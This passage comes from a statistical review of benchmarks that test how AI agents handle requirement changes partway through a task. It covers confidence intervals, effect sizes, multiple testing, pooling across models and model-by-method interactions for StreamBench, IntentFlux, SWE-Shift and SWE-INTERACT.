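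Copying a run at the point where the specification changes, then repairing one copy and restarting the other, would give especially closely matched pairs. StreamBench's test doesn't appear to benefit from pairing. Its 1,161 runs give about 232 for each of the five methods compared. By this report's calculation, an unpaired test with 232 independent runs per method would give an interval of about ±0.17, close to the published ±0.16.

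The paired bootstrap estimates a confidence interval by resampling the data:

1. For each task, average any repeated runs of each method and subtract one average from the other.
2. Draw tasks at random, with replacement, until the new sample has as many tasks as the original.
3. Calculate the average difference in the new sample.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the averages forms the interval.

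Zhang and colleagues use this method for IntentFlux. Claude Opus 4.7 earned full credit on 59.2% of tasks when they were stated directly and 18.4% when they were given through the hardest conversations, a drop of 40.8 percentage points with an interval of 30.4 to 51.2. By this report's calculation, the paired intervals for the eight models are 5% to 26% narrower than unpaired intervals would be.

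Current guidance on the bootstrap is inconsistent. Krishnamachari recommends it as the default but warns that it is too optimistic with fewer than about eight independent units. Arawjo advises against it below 100 items because most versions gave intervals that were too narrow. For paired pass-or-fail results, no version reached its nominal coverage even at 100 items. IntentFlux has 125 tasks, only slightly above Arawjo's threshold, but its drops are too large for this to change the conclusion.

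StreamBench has only three scenarios, and the bootstrap can't make up for that. Resampling individual runs treats runs from the same scenario as independent. Resampling whole scenarios accounts for the clustering but can produce only ten different combinations, far too few for a useful interval.

### Repeating runs or adding tasks

An agent can succeed on one attempt at a task and fail on the next. If an evaluator runs each of n tasks K times, the variance of the average score is:

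(variance between tasks + variance between runs of a task / K) / n

Repeating runs reduces only the variance from randomness between runs, while adding tasks also reduces the variance from the choice of tasks. In Miller's worked example, running each question twice instead of once cuts the total variance by a third and running it four times cuts it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

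Repeating each task is more valuable when the two systems are similar, because the same tasks tend to be hard for both and most of the remaining noise comes from individual runs. Wang found that this run-to-run noise was usually the larger part of the noise in paired comparisons of models. The same may well be true of two handling methods that use the same agent model, so several runs per task would be worthwhile.

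*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) gives a formula for the reliability of an average of n runs:

reliability = n × ICC / (1 + (n − 1) × ICC)

By this report's calculation, an evaluator would need 10 runs per question to reach a reliability of 0.8 at the lowest intraclass correlation (ICC) measured on GAIA, 0.304, and two runs at the highest, 0.774.

### Standardized effect sizes for waste

Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by their pooled standard deviation. Researchers conventionally call 0.8 a large effect. The measure can help when scales differ, but it is unreliable when a count hardly varies.

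In StreamBench, continuing never discards an action, and repairing usually discards zero or one. The difference of 0.74 actions has a d of 2.38. Repairing discards 10 fewer actions than restarting, but this larger difference has a d of only 2.05 because the number of actions that restarting discards varies more.

The value of d can also depend on how many runs with zero discarded actions the evaluator includes. Full-information runs, like continuing runs, never discard anything, so repairing differs from both by 0.74 actions, but d is 2.14 only in the comparison with full-information runs. This would happen if there were only about six full-information runs for every ten repairing runs, but as many continuing runs as repairing runs (this report's inference). With Claude Haiku 4.5, repairing discarded 1.00 action on average. If it discarded exactly one every time, the standard deviation would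 be zero and d would be undefined.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports values of d above 30 for some comparisons and warns against interpreting them as ordinary effect sizes, because they come from three nearly identical runs. For wasted actions, the difference in actions per run and the share of runs with any waste are much easier to interpret.

A count of zero can also be uncertain. If an evaluator found no uncorrected emails in 144 independent runs, the true rate could still be about 2%. A bootstrap would not show this uncertainty, because resampling zeros gives only zeros. The count of discarded actions under continuing has no such uncertainty, because it is zero by design.

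### Several comparisons at once

StreamBench's seven methods form 21 pairs. If all the methods were equally good and the tests were independent, testing every pair at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive about 66% of the time. The tests share runs, so the actual figure would differ, but the risk is still substantial. Breaking the results down by scenario, tool mix and kind of revision adds many more comparisons.

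Krishnamachari advises choosing one main comparison before the experiment and correcting the others for multiple testing. *evalci* (2026), a software library, applies corrections such as Holm's method across every pair of models, so that users can't correct only for the comparisons they choose to report. Holm's method ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. With 21 tests, the smallest must be below 0.05/21, the next below 0.05/20, and so on until a p-value misses its threshold.

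The largest difference between restarting and repairing in StreamBench is for withdrawals, where restarting averaged 0.52 points higher. If each method had 18 withdrawal runs, which seems likely from the averages, the interval for repairing minus restarting would be roughly −1.08 to +0.04, which includes zero even before any correction. The difference may be real, but it is too uncertain to be a good basis for choosing a method.

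A claim that two methods are equivalent for every kind of revision requires every test to pass. It therefore needs no correction for false positives, but it is harder to confirm. If five independent tests each have 80% power, the chance that all five pass is only 33%.

### Pooling results from different models

Zhai and colleagues calculated the interval of −0.27 to +0.05 from what they call a combined set of 1,161 runs with real language models, not from the main experiment. It is unclear which runs this set contains, because the three reported model groups have 1,008, 300 and 224 runs, or 1,532 in total.

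The averages don't fit a simple pool either. Repairing discarded an average of 0.74 actions per run in the combined set, but 0.78 for DeepSeek-V3 and 1.00 for both Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini. A pooled average can't be lower than the average of every group in it, so the combined set must leave out some of these runs, include other runs, or both. Until someone recalculates the interval from the individual runs, the main experiment is a safer basis for the comparison. Assuming independent runs, an unpaired calculation from its published averages and standard deviations gives an interval of −0.30 to +0.10, which is even weaker evidence of equal quality.

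Pooling runs across models can also create a difference between methods that doesn't exist within any one model. Suppose repairing and restarting both average 3.1 with a strong model and 1.9 with a weak one, and each method has 144 runs with the strong model, but repairing has 36 runs with the weak model and restarting has 17. The pooled averages are 2.86 for repairing and 2.97 for restarting, so repairing looks worse only because a larger share of its runs used the weak model. StreamBench's group sizes for GPT-4o-mini range from 17 to 36 per method. Comparing the methods within each model first would avoid this error.

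A group with almost no variation can make a pooled result look more precise than it is. *CoVeR* (2026), a study of when to check retrieved evidence, acknowledges that one of its three datasets barely varied, which narrowed the pooled interval. The study excluded that dataset from its pooled equivalence test, following a rule set before the main experiment.

An average pooled across models can hide a difference within one model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, repairing scored 2.07 and restarting scored 2.48. Treating the 60 runs per method as independent gives an interval of −0.77 to −0.05 for the difference, repairing minus restarting (this report's calculation), so restarting was probably better for that model in these scenarios.

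## Whether a method's advantage carries over to other model families

Zhai and colleagues ran most of StreamBench on a single agent model, DeepSeek-V3, and repeated the comparison of five handling methods on Claude Haiku 4.5 (60 runs per method) and GPT-4o-mini (17 to 36 runs per method). They conclude that a method wastes about the same amount of work on every model, while the quality of its results depends on how capable the model is.

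All three models are old or small. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini date from 2024. Haiku 4.5 came out in October 2025, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* calls it a small model. The best models now score above 170 on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Haiku 4.5 scores 143 (Epoch AI, *Claude Haiku 4.5*), DeepSeek-V3 scores 132 (Epoch AI, *DeepSeek-V3*) and GPT-4o-mini scores 126 (Epoch AI, *GPT-4o mini*). Even a result that held on all three might not hold on current models.

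### Why the waste figures hardly change

The table shows the average number of earlier actions discarded per run. The last row comes from simulated runs in which a simple program replaced the language model and some tools had effects that were hard to undo.

| Agent model | Repair | Restart | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.78 | 11.41 | 14.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.00 | 13.57 | 13.6 |
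| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 | 10.76 | 10.8 |
| No language model | About 0.7 | About 8.8 | About 13 (this report's calculation) |

The similarity across models is largely a result of how the test is designed. The revision always arrives just after the action it contradicts, so the repair rule has about one action to discard, while restarting discards everything before the revision. A program that cannot plan or understand a request produces much the same pattern. The similarity is therefore little evidence about the models, although Zhai and colleagues present it as confirmation that their theorem holds for any model.

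A model can still affect the counts a little. One that prepares more before sending its first email has more work to lose in a restart, and one that misses the conflict discards nothing in a repair. Even the difference between 0.78 and 1.00 may have another cause. In a quarter of the DeepSeek runs, every tool was read-only or exactly undoable, so the repair rule should have found nothing to discard. One discarded action in each of the other runs would give an average of 0.75, close to the reported 0.78. Haiku's runs may have left out that mix of tools, which would explain its average of 1.00. This is an inference, and it conflicts with Zhai and colleagues' statement that they used the same set of conditions for every model.

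Measuring waste is more informative about a model when the agent decides for itself how to respond, as in InterruptBench. Zou and colleagues compared runs with and without the user's message on tasks that a model completed only with it. With the message, Claude Opus 4.5 took 2.21 fewer actions and wrote 93 fewer output tokens, while Haiku wrote more tokens. StreamBench could also test this by sending the revision several steps after the action it conflicts with and letting each agent choose which of the later steps to keep.

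### Quality as a share of the available gap

To compare quality across models, Zhai and colleagues use the gap between ignoring the revision and knowing about it from the start. The share of this gap that a method closes is:

share = (Q_method − Q_ignore) / (Q_full − Q_ignore)

The paper reports this share only for repairing on DeepSeek-V3, where it is about 60%. The table's shares for the other methods and for Haiku are this report's own, calculated the same way. The paper has no equivalent table of quality scores for GPT-4o-mini.

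| Method | DeepSeek-V3 quality | Share of gap | Haiku quality | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 3.79 | 100% | 3.74 | 100% |
| Restart | 3.17 | 66% | 2.48 | 24% |
| Repair | 3.07 | 60% | 2.07 | −1% |
| Continue | 2.78 | 44% | 1.88 | −12% |
| Ignore | 1.99 | 0% | 2.08 | 0% |

On Haiku, repairing did no better than ignoring the user, and continuing did slightly worse. Ignoring rose from last place to third in the printed averages, although restarting still beat repairing and repairing still beat continuing. Zhai and colleagues nevertheless write that scores on Haiku shift down by about a point and keep their order. Repairing did lose a full point, but full information lost only 0.05 points and ignoring gained 0.09. They also describe repairing as closer to full information on Haiku, but the gap grew from 0.72 to 1.67.

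The share has several weaknesses as a measure. It depends on three averages, so it is less certain than it looks. Treating all runs as independent, the 95% interval for repairing is about 50% to 70% on DeepSeek and −23% to +22% on Haiku. For restarting on Haiku, it is 6% to 42%. (These intervals are approximate and are this report's calculations.)

When the gap is narrow, a small change in quality produces a large change in the share of the gap. In the DeepSeek runs, the gap was 0.75 points for additions and 2.88 for withdrawals, so a tenth of a point is 13% of the gap for additions and 3% for withdrawals. The overall figure of 60% also combines results that range from 31% for withdrawals to 84% for changes of priority.

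One model can close more of the gap between ignoring a revision and having full information than another model does, yet give the user a worse result. Suppose ignoring the revision scores 2.0 on both models. On the stronger model, full information scores 4.0 and repairing scores 3.0, so repairing closes 50% of the gap. On the weaker model, full information scores 3.2 and repairing scores 2.9, so repairing closes 75%. The raw scores need to appear next to the percentages so that readers can see this.

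### Testing whether the advantage changed

A method-by-model interaction exists when the difference between two methods depends on the model. For repairing and restarting, the interaction is:

(repair − restart on Haiku) − (repair − restart on DeepSeek)

The table gives this calculation and two others like it. The intervals are this report's own, based on the published averages and standard deviations.

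| Comparison | DeepSeek-V3 | Haiku | Interaction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair − restart | −0.10 | −0.41 | −0.31 | −0.72 to +0.10 |
| Repair − continue | +0.29 | +0.19 | −0.10 | −0.57 to +0.37 |
| Repair − ignore | +1.08 | −0.01 | −1.09 | −1.54 to −0.64 |

Restarting probably beat repairing on Haiku, as the previous section showed, but the interval for repairing and restarting includes zero, so these data can't establish that restarting's lead was larger there than on DeepSeek. They also don't show that the lead was the same, because the interval includes a change of 0.7 points.

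It is much clearer that repairing loses its advantage over ignoring. The loss is more than a point, and its interval is well away from zero.

All three intervals assume that every run is independent. With only three scenarios, the true uncertainty could be larger.

Zhai and colleagues also report that repairing's lead over continuing shrinks with capability, from 0.33 on DeepSeek to 0.18 on Haiku and 0.03 on GPT-4o-mini. The 0.33 matches their combined set of runs, while the main DeepSeek averages give 0.29. The evidence for a trend is weak because, with about 25 runs per method, the GPT-4o-mini figure would have an interval of roughly ±0.6 if its scores varied as much as Haiku's (this report's calculation).

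### Whether Haiku was the weaker model

Zhai and colleagues attribute the lower scores to capability. They say repairing helps only if the agent can make a coherent new plan after the rollback, and that "smaller" agents do this less well. But Haiku scores 11 points higher than DeepSeek-V3 on Epoch AI's index, and it did almost as well as DeepSeek on StreamBench when it had the full specification from the start.

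It isn't certain which DeepSeek model they used. They call it DeepSeek-V3 and give its API name as "deepseek-chat". According to DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026), that name pointed to the original V3 only until March 2025. It pointed to V3.2-Exp from 29 September 2025, to V3.2 from 1 December, and to V4-Flash from 24 April 2026. Haiku 4.5 came out in October 2025, so if they ran both experiments at about the same time and used DeepSeek's own API for the DeepSeek agent, that agent was probably V3.2-Exp or later. V3.2-Exp scores 144 in Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp*, level with Haiku. Lower general capability could explain Haiku's results if the DeepSeek agent was V4-Flash, but probably not if it was an earlier version.

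Haiku might still be worse at recovering partway through a task, since models from the same developer can differ a lot in this. *When to Intervene?* (2026) tracked errors made by computer-use agents and found that 54.8% of 1,202 errors on one benchmark resolved without outside help. On shared tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's recovery rate was 20.6 percentage points higher than Claude 3.7's. The study didn't change the specification, though, and an agent that notices its own mistake has a different problem from one whose correct work has become outdated.

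StreamBench's restart results suggest that planning from half-finished work is not the whole explanation. A restarting agent starts with an empty context and the revised specification, so its task is much like that of an agent with full information. Yet on Haiku, restarting scored 1.26 points below full information, twice the difference on DeepSeek.

Haiku may often have stopped before the job was done in its restarted runs, either because it reached the step limit or because it declared the task finished too early. Those runs took 24.8 steps and discarded 13.57, which leaves about 11, while Haiku needed 14.2 steps for the task when it had full information. DeepSeek had 18.8 steps left after the discarded ones and needed 18.0. The counts of discarded actions have problems, so this comparison is only suggestive. Giving each agent a fresh step limit after the revision and recording why every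 run ended would test whether Haiku stopped early.

An evaluator could test replanning separately by saving the state left by a repair and presenting it as a new task. The agent would see the remaining drafts, the correction already sent and the revised specification, but none of the earlier conversation. If Haiku then did well, the old conversation would be a more likely cause of the problem than an inability to plan from half-finished work. Repeating the test on a small, a medium and a large model of the same generation and family would show whether the problem lessens as models get larger.

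### Other explanations for the difference

**Prompts.** If Zhai and colleagues refined their prompts while watching DeepSeek's runs, the prompts may suit DeepSeek better than Haiku. Research on prompt optimisation gives some reason to suspect this:

- *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) optimised prompts on a version of DeepSeek-V3 and then used them with Llama 3.3 and GPT-4.1. The gains were generally smaller on the other models, and in a few cases the new prompt did worse than the original.
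- *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) exchanged optimised prompts among 11 models, and accuracy fell by an average of 1.4% when a prompt moved to a different model.
- *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) found more gains than losses, with accuracy rising in 31 of 49 transfers and falling in 16. But the prompt that helped its own model most made five of the seven other models worse.

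A prompt can also help several model families at once. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) sent updates to models that were still reasoning about a mathematics or programming problem. Adding short guidance to the update restored the accuracy lost to the updates on two easier sets of mathematics problems and reduced the loss on harder mathematics and programming. The main tests covered Qwen3, GPT-OSS and Magistral. These models had no tools and no earlier actions to undo, so the same guidance might help less when an agent has already emailed a proposal.

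For StreamBench, the evaluator could tune a separate set of prompts for each model, with equal effort and on scenarios kept out of the final test. Running every model with every set would show how much of Haiku's disadvantage comes from the prompts.

A DeepSeek model scored all the runs, including DeepSeek's own. Awuni and colleagues and *The Judge Is Not Impartial* found that judges often favour their own model or family, by amounts that differ between judges. But if the judge raised every DeepSeek score by the same amount, the difference between repairing and restarting would not change. There is also little sign of such a bonus, since DeepSeek scored only 0.05 higher than Haiku when both had full information and 0.09 lower when both ignored the revision.

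The judge's preference could explain the results only if it depended on the handling method. For example, the judge might accept a vague correction email from DeepSeek because the wording is familiar. The evaluator can check this without rerunning any agents by having judges from several model families score the saved results, along with people who don't know which model produced them.

StreamBench's scores can't go below 1, so if a model fails most runs under every method, all the methods score near 1 and look alike. Zhai and colleagues describe something like this floor effect for GPT-4o-mini, where quality collapsed for every method that received the revision late. That could explain why repairing beat continuing by only 0.03 with that model, in which case the small gap wouldn't mean the two methods are equally good.

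A floor effect is a poor explanation for Haiku's results, because restarting beat repairing by a wider margin with Haiku than with DeepSeek, and a floor effect tends to shrink differences. Easier versions of the same scenarios would leave room for differences to appear with weak models, as would harder versions with current models that might otherwise get full scores everywhere. The evaluator should also report how many runs got each score, since an average of 2 could mean that every run was poor or that a quarter were perfect and the rest failed.

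Three scenarios, five kinds of revision and four mixes of tools make 60 combinations. Haiku's 60 runs per method are enough to cover each combination once, but GPT-4o-mini's 17 to 36 runs per method are not. The methods may therefore have been tested on different combinations with GPT-4o-mini, and a method that got more of the easy ones would look better for that reason alone.

Haiku's runs may also have left out the tool mix in which everything can be undone. DeepSeek's scores were highest with that mix, and leaving it out lowers DeepSeek's average by 0.19 for repairing and 0.27 for restarting, by this report's calculation from the breakdown by tool mix. Both drops are far smaller than the full point that repairing lost on Haiku, and the omission would have lowered restarting's score more than repairing's. The evaluator can rule out this problem by comparing only the combinations that every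 model and method completed.

### Crossed designs

In a crossed design, every model runs with every method on the same tasks. This lets the evaluator split quality into parts:

quality = overall average + model effect + method effect + interaction + noise

If each method ran on a different model, we couldn't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the model. StreamBench tests each of its five main methods on all of its models, but it tests the checkpoint and LangGraph-style methods only on DeepSeek.

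No published experiment tests different ways of handling revisions on each of a large set of current models. Several experiments do this with harnesses (also called scaffolds), which is a similar problem because both concern software built around a model.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models with three harnesses on GAIA's general-assistant questions. The first harness was a simple loop of reasoning and acting, the second divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third wrote a full plan before acting. On the harder questions, switching from the first harness to the second raised accuracy by 19 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 22 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 28 for Claude Opus 4.7. The gains for Gemini 3.1 Pro (6 points) and GPT-5.5 (2 points) were smaller and could be due to chance.

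Starace concludes that model family mattered more than capability. The results for the three Claude models support this, but the test included only one Gemini model and one GPT model, so their results could reflect those individual models rather than their families. The simple loop also had different tools from the other harnesses, which could have disadvantaged the Claude models in particular.

The same experiment shows why a trend can't be inferred from one small model. On the easier questions, the gap between the best and worst harness shrank with model size, from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. These figures exclude attempts affected by a software fault that occurred only with the Claude models. Counting those attempts as failures reduces Opus's gap on the harder questions from 28 points to 14, so a technical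 fault in one family's runs can easily distort an interaction between harness and model.

Public results on coding tasks suggest that a harness's advantage carries over to other models fairly well, though not completely. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analysed 166 runs of SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. Most models had run with only one harness, so Bulut also examined a smaller group of 10 models and 10 harnesses that overlapped. In that group, models accounted for 81% of the variance in ability, harnesses for 14%, and particular pairings of the two for 5%. One harness, from the company EPAM, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet its best result, 53%, but GPT-4o scored only 26% with it, compared with 38% to 39% with two others.

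For someone choosing a harness, the relevant comparison for the 5% interaction is the harness effect, which is about three times as large, rather than the 81%. The same comparison matters for *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which calls the interaction between model and harness negligible. The interaction explained just 0.5% of the variance in 60,112 safety test results, but the average effect of the harness was also only about 0.5%, by this report's calculation from the printed ratios. The study is therefore good evidence that harnesses hardly mattered on those tests, but not that a harness with a large effect would have the same effect on every model.

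The two percentages also have different denominators. Bulut's includes only the differences in ability between runs, while the safety study's includes the variation among individual test results, which makes every systematic effect look smaller.

Small experiments that test every method with every model can find large differences but leave them uncertain. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran three models with four harnesses on 15 customer-service tasks. One harness was the worst for all three models. Another, which included worked examples, was among the best for Sonnet 4.6 and the second worst for Haiku 4.5. But each combination attempted each task only once, so a single task changes a score by almost 7 percentage points, and a few lucky runs could change the pattern.

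A larger study is feasible. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) tested 260 configurations, covering five agent designs, three model families and six benchmarks, with standard tools, prompts and computing budgets. Standard prompts keep the evaluator from giving one model more help than another, though the comparison may still be unfair if the wording suits one family best. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) explains that an evaluator can tell a general interaction between model and harness from a benchmark-specific one only if the same pairing recurs across benchmarks. The difference between Haiku and DeepSeek on StreamBench could be specific to planning events, arranging travel and publishing reports.

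For mid-task revisions, an experiment could test each handling method on several sizes of current model from two or more families. Each model would work up to the change point, where the harness would copy the run and apply a different method to each copy. The evaluator could also have every model take over the same saved run. Differences between models that appeared only when they did their own earlier work would come from that work, and differences that remained when they shared a saved run would come from how they responded to the revision.

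Detecting an interaction takes many runs because it is a difference between two differences, each with its own noise. For an 80% chance of detecting a true interaction of 0.31 points, the evaluator would need about 280 independent runs per method on each model (this report's calculation, using StreamBench's spread of scores). Writing enough different scenarios is harder than paying for the runs. Zhai and colleagues spent about $70 on model access for the whole study, or roughly 5 cents per run with a real language model, although current models would cost more.

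### What two or three models can show

StreamBench found a large advantage for repairing over ignoring on DeepSeek (1.08 points) and none on Haiku. This shows that the advantage is not universal, but two models are too few to establish how much it typically varies or to predict what it will be on another model.

This report calculated 95% intervals for a method's average effect across all models, assuming that the tested models are a random sample. The interval for the difference between repairing and restarting, based on two models, runs from −2.2 to +1.7, almost the full width of the 1-to-5 scale. The paper gives the difference between repairing and continuing for all three models, which narrows the interval to between −0.2 and +0.5. Even the narrower interval understates the uncertainty, because researchers choose models for price and availability, not at random.

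A method can also improve quality on average without improving it on every model. If the average improvement were 0.2 points and the effect varied between models with a standard deviation of 0.2, the method would lower quality on about 16% of models, assuming a normal distribution. A company that offers one default setting for many models might accept that, but a developer who uses only one of the affected models would not.

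A method that helps on every tested model may still fail to help on others. If it helps on three randomly chosen models, it could fail to help on up to 63% of all models, at the 95% confidence level. With ten successes out of ten, the limit is 26%, and lowering the limit to 5% takes 59 successes out of 59. These figures assume that the evaluator measured each model's result without error and that the models are independent. Three sizes of Claude share much of their training, so they provide less evidence than three models from different developers.

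## Comparing models with one another

Researchers can compare models by their success rate after a revision, by how much the revision lowers that rate, or by the share of earlier success they keep. On SWE-Shift, the coding benchmark that copies a run and applies a change to one of the copies, a different model ranks highest on each measure. GPT-6 Astra has the highest success rate after the change (24.79%), Claude Fable 5.1 has the largest drop (43.68 points), and Kimi-K2.6 keeps the largest share of its earlier success (34.63%).

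Someone choosing a model for work whose requirements often change mainly needs to know the success rate after the change. The loss and the share are more useful to developers, because they help separate difficulty handling the change from difficulty with the task itself.

### SWE-Shift's 17 systems

Huang and colleagues tested each system on 120 scenarios with the change at nine positions, which gives 1,080 pairs of runs. For each pair, let C be 1 if the agent succeeds on the unchanged copy, S be 1 if it succeeds on the changed copy, and P be 1 if it verifiably finished the task before the change was due. Otherwise each is 0. The credit for a pair is:

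K = max(C × S, P)

The paired success rate is the weighted average of K. The conditional retention rate is:

retention = Σ wCS / Σ wC

The weights w give each of the benchmark's 12 kinds of change equal influence. Retention is the share of tasks solved in the unchanged copy that the agent also solves in the changed copy. The "points lost" column was calculated by subtraction for this report. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

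| System | Unchanged copy | Changed copy | Points lost | Paired success | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.35 | 24.79 | 42.56 | 20.34 | 30.20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.01 | 18.33 | 43.68 | 16.88 | 26.02 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.76 | 16.09 | 37.67 | 14.78 | 26.54 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.22 | 12.56 | 33.66 | 11.30 | 23.94 |
| Kimi-K3 | 31.41 | 12.09 | 19.32 | 8.20 | 25.12 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 29.37 | 10.29 | 19.08 | 8.83 | 29.15 |
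| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 23.65 | 8.63 | 15.02 | 7.60 | 30.99 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 20.50 | 7.97 | 12.53 | 7.10 | 34.63 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 19.84 | 5.97 | 13.87 | 6.20 | 29.08 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 19.50 | 6.75 | 12.75 | 5.30 | 25.18 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 19.47 | 5.91 | 13.56 | 5.70 | 27.84 |
| Devstral 2 | 19.44 | 5.29 | 14.15 | 4.70 | 22.07 |
| Agents-A1 | 14.63 | 5.72 | 8.91 | 4.50 | 29.01 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 13.17 | 5.43 | 7.74 | 4.34 | 30.45 |
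| MiMo V2.5-Pro | 12.03 | 3.61 | 8.42 | 2.60 | 21.26 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 11.23 | 1.16 | 10.07 | 0.90 | 6.02 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 10.71 | 4.12 | 6.59 | 2.10 | 14.97 |

A low starting score limits how many points a system can lose. Qwen3-Coder-Next lost the fewest points, but it started with only 10.71, and its retention was the second lowest.

Retention avoids that problem but has others. It depends partly on how consistent a system is, because a success on the changed copy counts only if the unchanged copy also succeeded. Kimi-K2.6's retention is 9.5 points higher than Kimi-K3's. Yet if one simply divides the changed-copy rate by the unchanged-copy rate, the two models are almost level, at 38.9% and 38.5%. About a third of Kimi-K3's successes on changed copies came in pairs where the unchanged copy had failed, compared with about a tenth for Kimi-K2.6. Some of these changes may have helped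 the agent, but chance differences between the copies are a likely reason too. By the simple ratio, Qwen3.8-27B would lead with 41.2%. (These are this report's calculations.)

Huang and colleagues report their main results without intervals, so the intervals here are rough calculations made for this report. Kimi-K2.6 leads GPT-6 Astra by 4.4 points on retention. The 95% interval for that lead would be about ±7 points if all 1,080 pairs were independent, and about ±21 points if the nine positions of each scenario always gave the same result. The scenarios also share only 23 starting snapshots of code, which widens the uncertainty. Uncertainty of this size is far too small to explain GPT-6 Astra's lead over a system like Kimi-K2.6 on the unchanged copies, but the order of neighbouring systems is much less certain.

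**Early completion.** Paired success gives credit for finishing early, which doesn't require adaptation. This is why MiniMax-M3's paired success (6.20%) is higher than its success on changed copies (5.97%). Multiplying each system's retention by its unchanged-copy rate removes the early completions, because retention already excludes them from its numerator. The effect is small, lowering the scores by at most 0.75 points and leaving the order of the 17 systems the same.

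The mix of changes matters more. Kimi-K3 reached 63.50% paired success when a user had added code to the part of the program the agent was editing. This is one of 12 equally weighted kinds of change, so it contributes about 5.3 of Kimi-K3's 8.2 points overall. A benchmark with fewer changes of this kind would rank Kimi-K3 lower.

All 17 systems scored zero when a tool or session changed and when the agent's evidence had become outdated. These zeros are weaker evidence about adaptation than they look, because GPT-5.6 Sol also failed the unchanged copy in all four cases that Huang and colleagues examined, two for each kind of change. It also failed both the changed and unchanged copies in the two cases where the goal was revised, the kind of change closest to a user's revision.

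The strongest systems' lead also shrinks when the change comes late. Paired success was 20.05 points lower at the last three change positions than at the first three for GPT-6 Astra, and 12 to 15 points lower for GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Claude models. It was 1.6 to 3.0 points higher for DeepSeek V4-Flash, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.3-Flash. This may be because a strong agent gets more done in the same number of actions, so a late change can disrupt more work.

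### IntentFlux's eight models

IntentFlux offers better evidence on uncertainty because Zhang and colleagues calculated paired intervals for every model. The table shows the share of 125 tasks that earned full credit when the user stated the final task directly, the share after the hardest conversations, and the loss in the easiest conversations.

| Model | Stated directly | Hardest conversations | Loss in easiest | Loss in hardest (95% interval) |
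|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.640 | 0.192 | 0.192 | 0.448 (0.360 to 0.536) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.592 | 0.184 | 0.248 | 0.408 (0.304 to 0.512) |
| HY3 | 0.592 | 0.200 | 0.264 | 0.392 (0.304 to 0.480) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.584 | 0.200 | 0.216 | 0.384 (0.296 to 0.472) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.608 | 0.224 | 0.232 | 0.384 (0.304 to 0.472) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.632 | 0.264 | 0.248 | 0.368 (0.280 to 0.456) |
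| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.592 | 0.232 | 0.304 | 0.360 (0.280 to 0.448) |
| GLM 5.2 | 0.576 | 0.232 | 0.208 | 0.344 (0.264 to 0.432) |

In the hardest conversations, success fell by between 0.344 and 0.448 for all eight models, with every interval far from zero. The intervals for the losses at the two easier levels also exclude zero. This is strong evidence that changing requirements in this way lowers success for every model tested.

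The evidence for ranking the models is weak. The largest and smallest losses differ by 0.104, with an interval of about −0.02 to +0.23 if the two estimates are treated as independent (this report's calculation). A paired comparison might narrow this interval. The ranking also changes with difficulty. Qwen3.6 Plus had the smallest loss in the easiest conversations and the largest in the hardest, while Qwen3.5-122B went from the largest loss to the second smallest.

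DeepSeek-V4-Flash played the user in every conversation. People or another model might word the revisions differently, and some of the tested models might perform better with that wording.

### SWE-INTERACT and the simulated user

Raghavendra and colleagues tested agents on the same 75 tasks in two ways. They either gave the agent the full specification at the start or had SWE-INTERACT's simulated developer send messages gradually, with a mix of revisions and follow-up requests. The best models succeeded about 50% of the time with the full specification and about 25% with gradual messages, which also led them to take three to four times as many steps.

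| Model | Full specification | Interactive | Steps | Cost per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% | 56 → 181 | $5.09 → $11.80 |
| GPT 5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% | 109 → 425 | $2.78 → $9.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.7% | 54 → 175 | $2.96 → $6.10 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% | 72 → 217 | $2.55 → $7.40 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% | 86 → 144 | – |

The effect is larger when cost is divided by success rate. The average cost per solved task rose from about $6 to $40 for GPT 5.5 and from about $10 to $44 for Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest cost per solved task in the interactive version, about $33, but it solved fewer tasks than the other two models (this report's calculations).

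Sonnet also kept by far the largest share of its success, but this may be misleading. Raghavendra and colleagues ran the full-specification version only once. Sonnet succeeded on 16 of 75 tasks in that run, so its true success rate could be anywhere from about 14% to 32%. It could therefore have lost much more than the observed 2.7 points, or nothing at all.

Each model attempted the 75 interactive tasks twice. Opus succeeded in 40 of 150 trials and GPT 5.5 in 37, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Opus leads Kimi by 12 percentage points, with an interval of about 3 to 21 if the trials are independent. That interval excludes zero, even though the published intervals for the two models overlap slightly. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because two trials of the same task are not fully independent.

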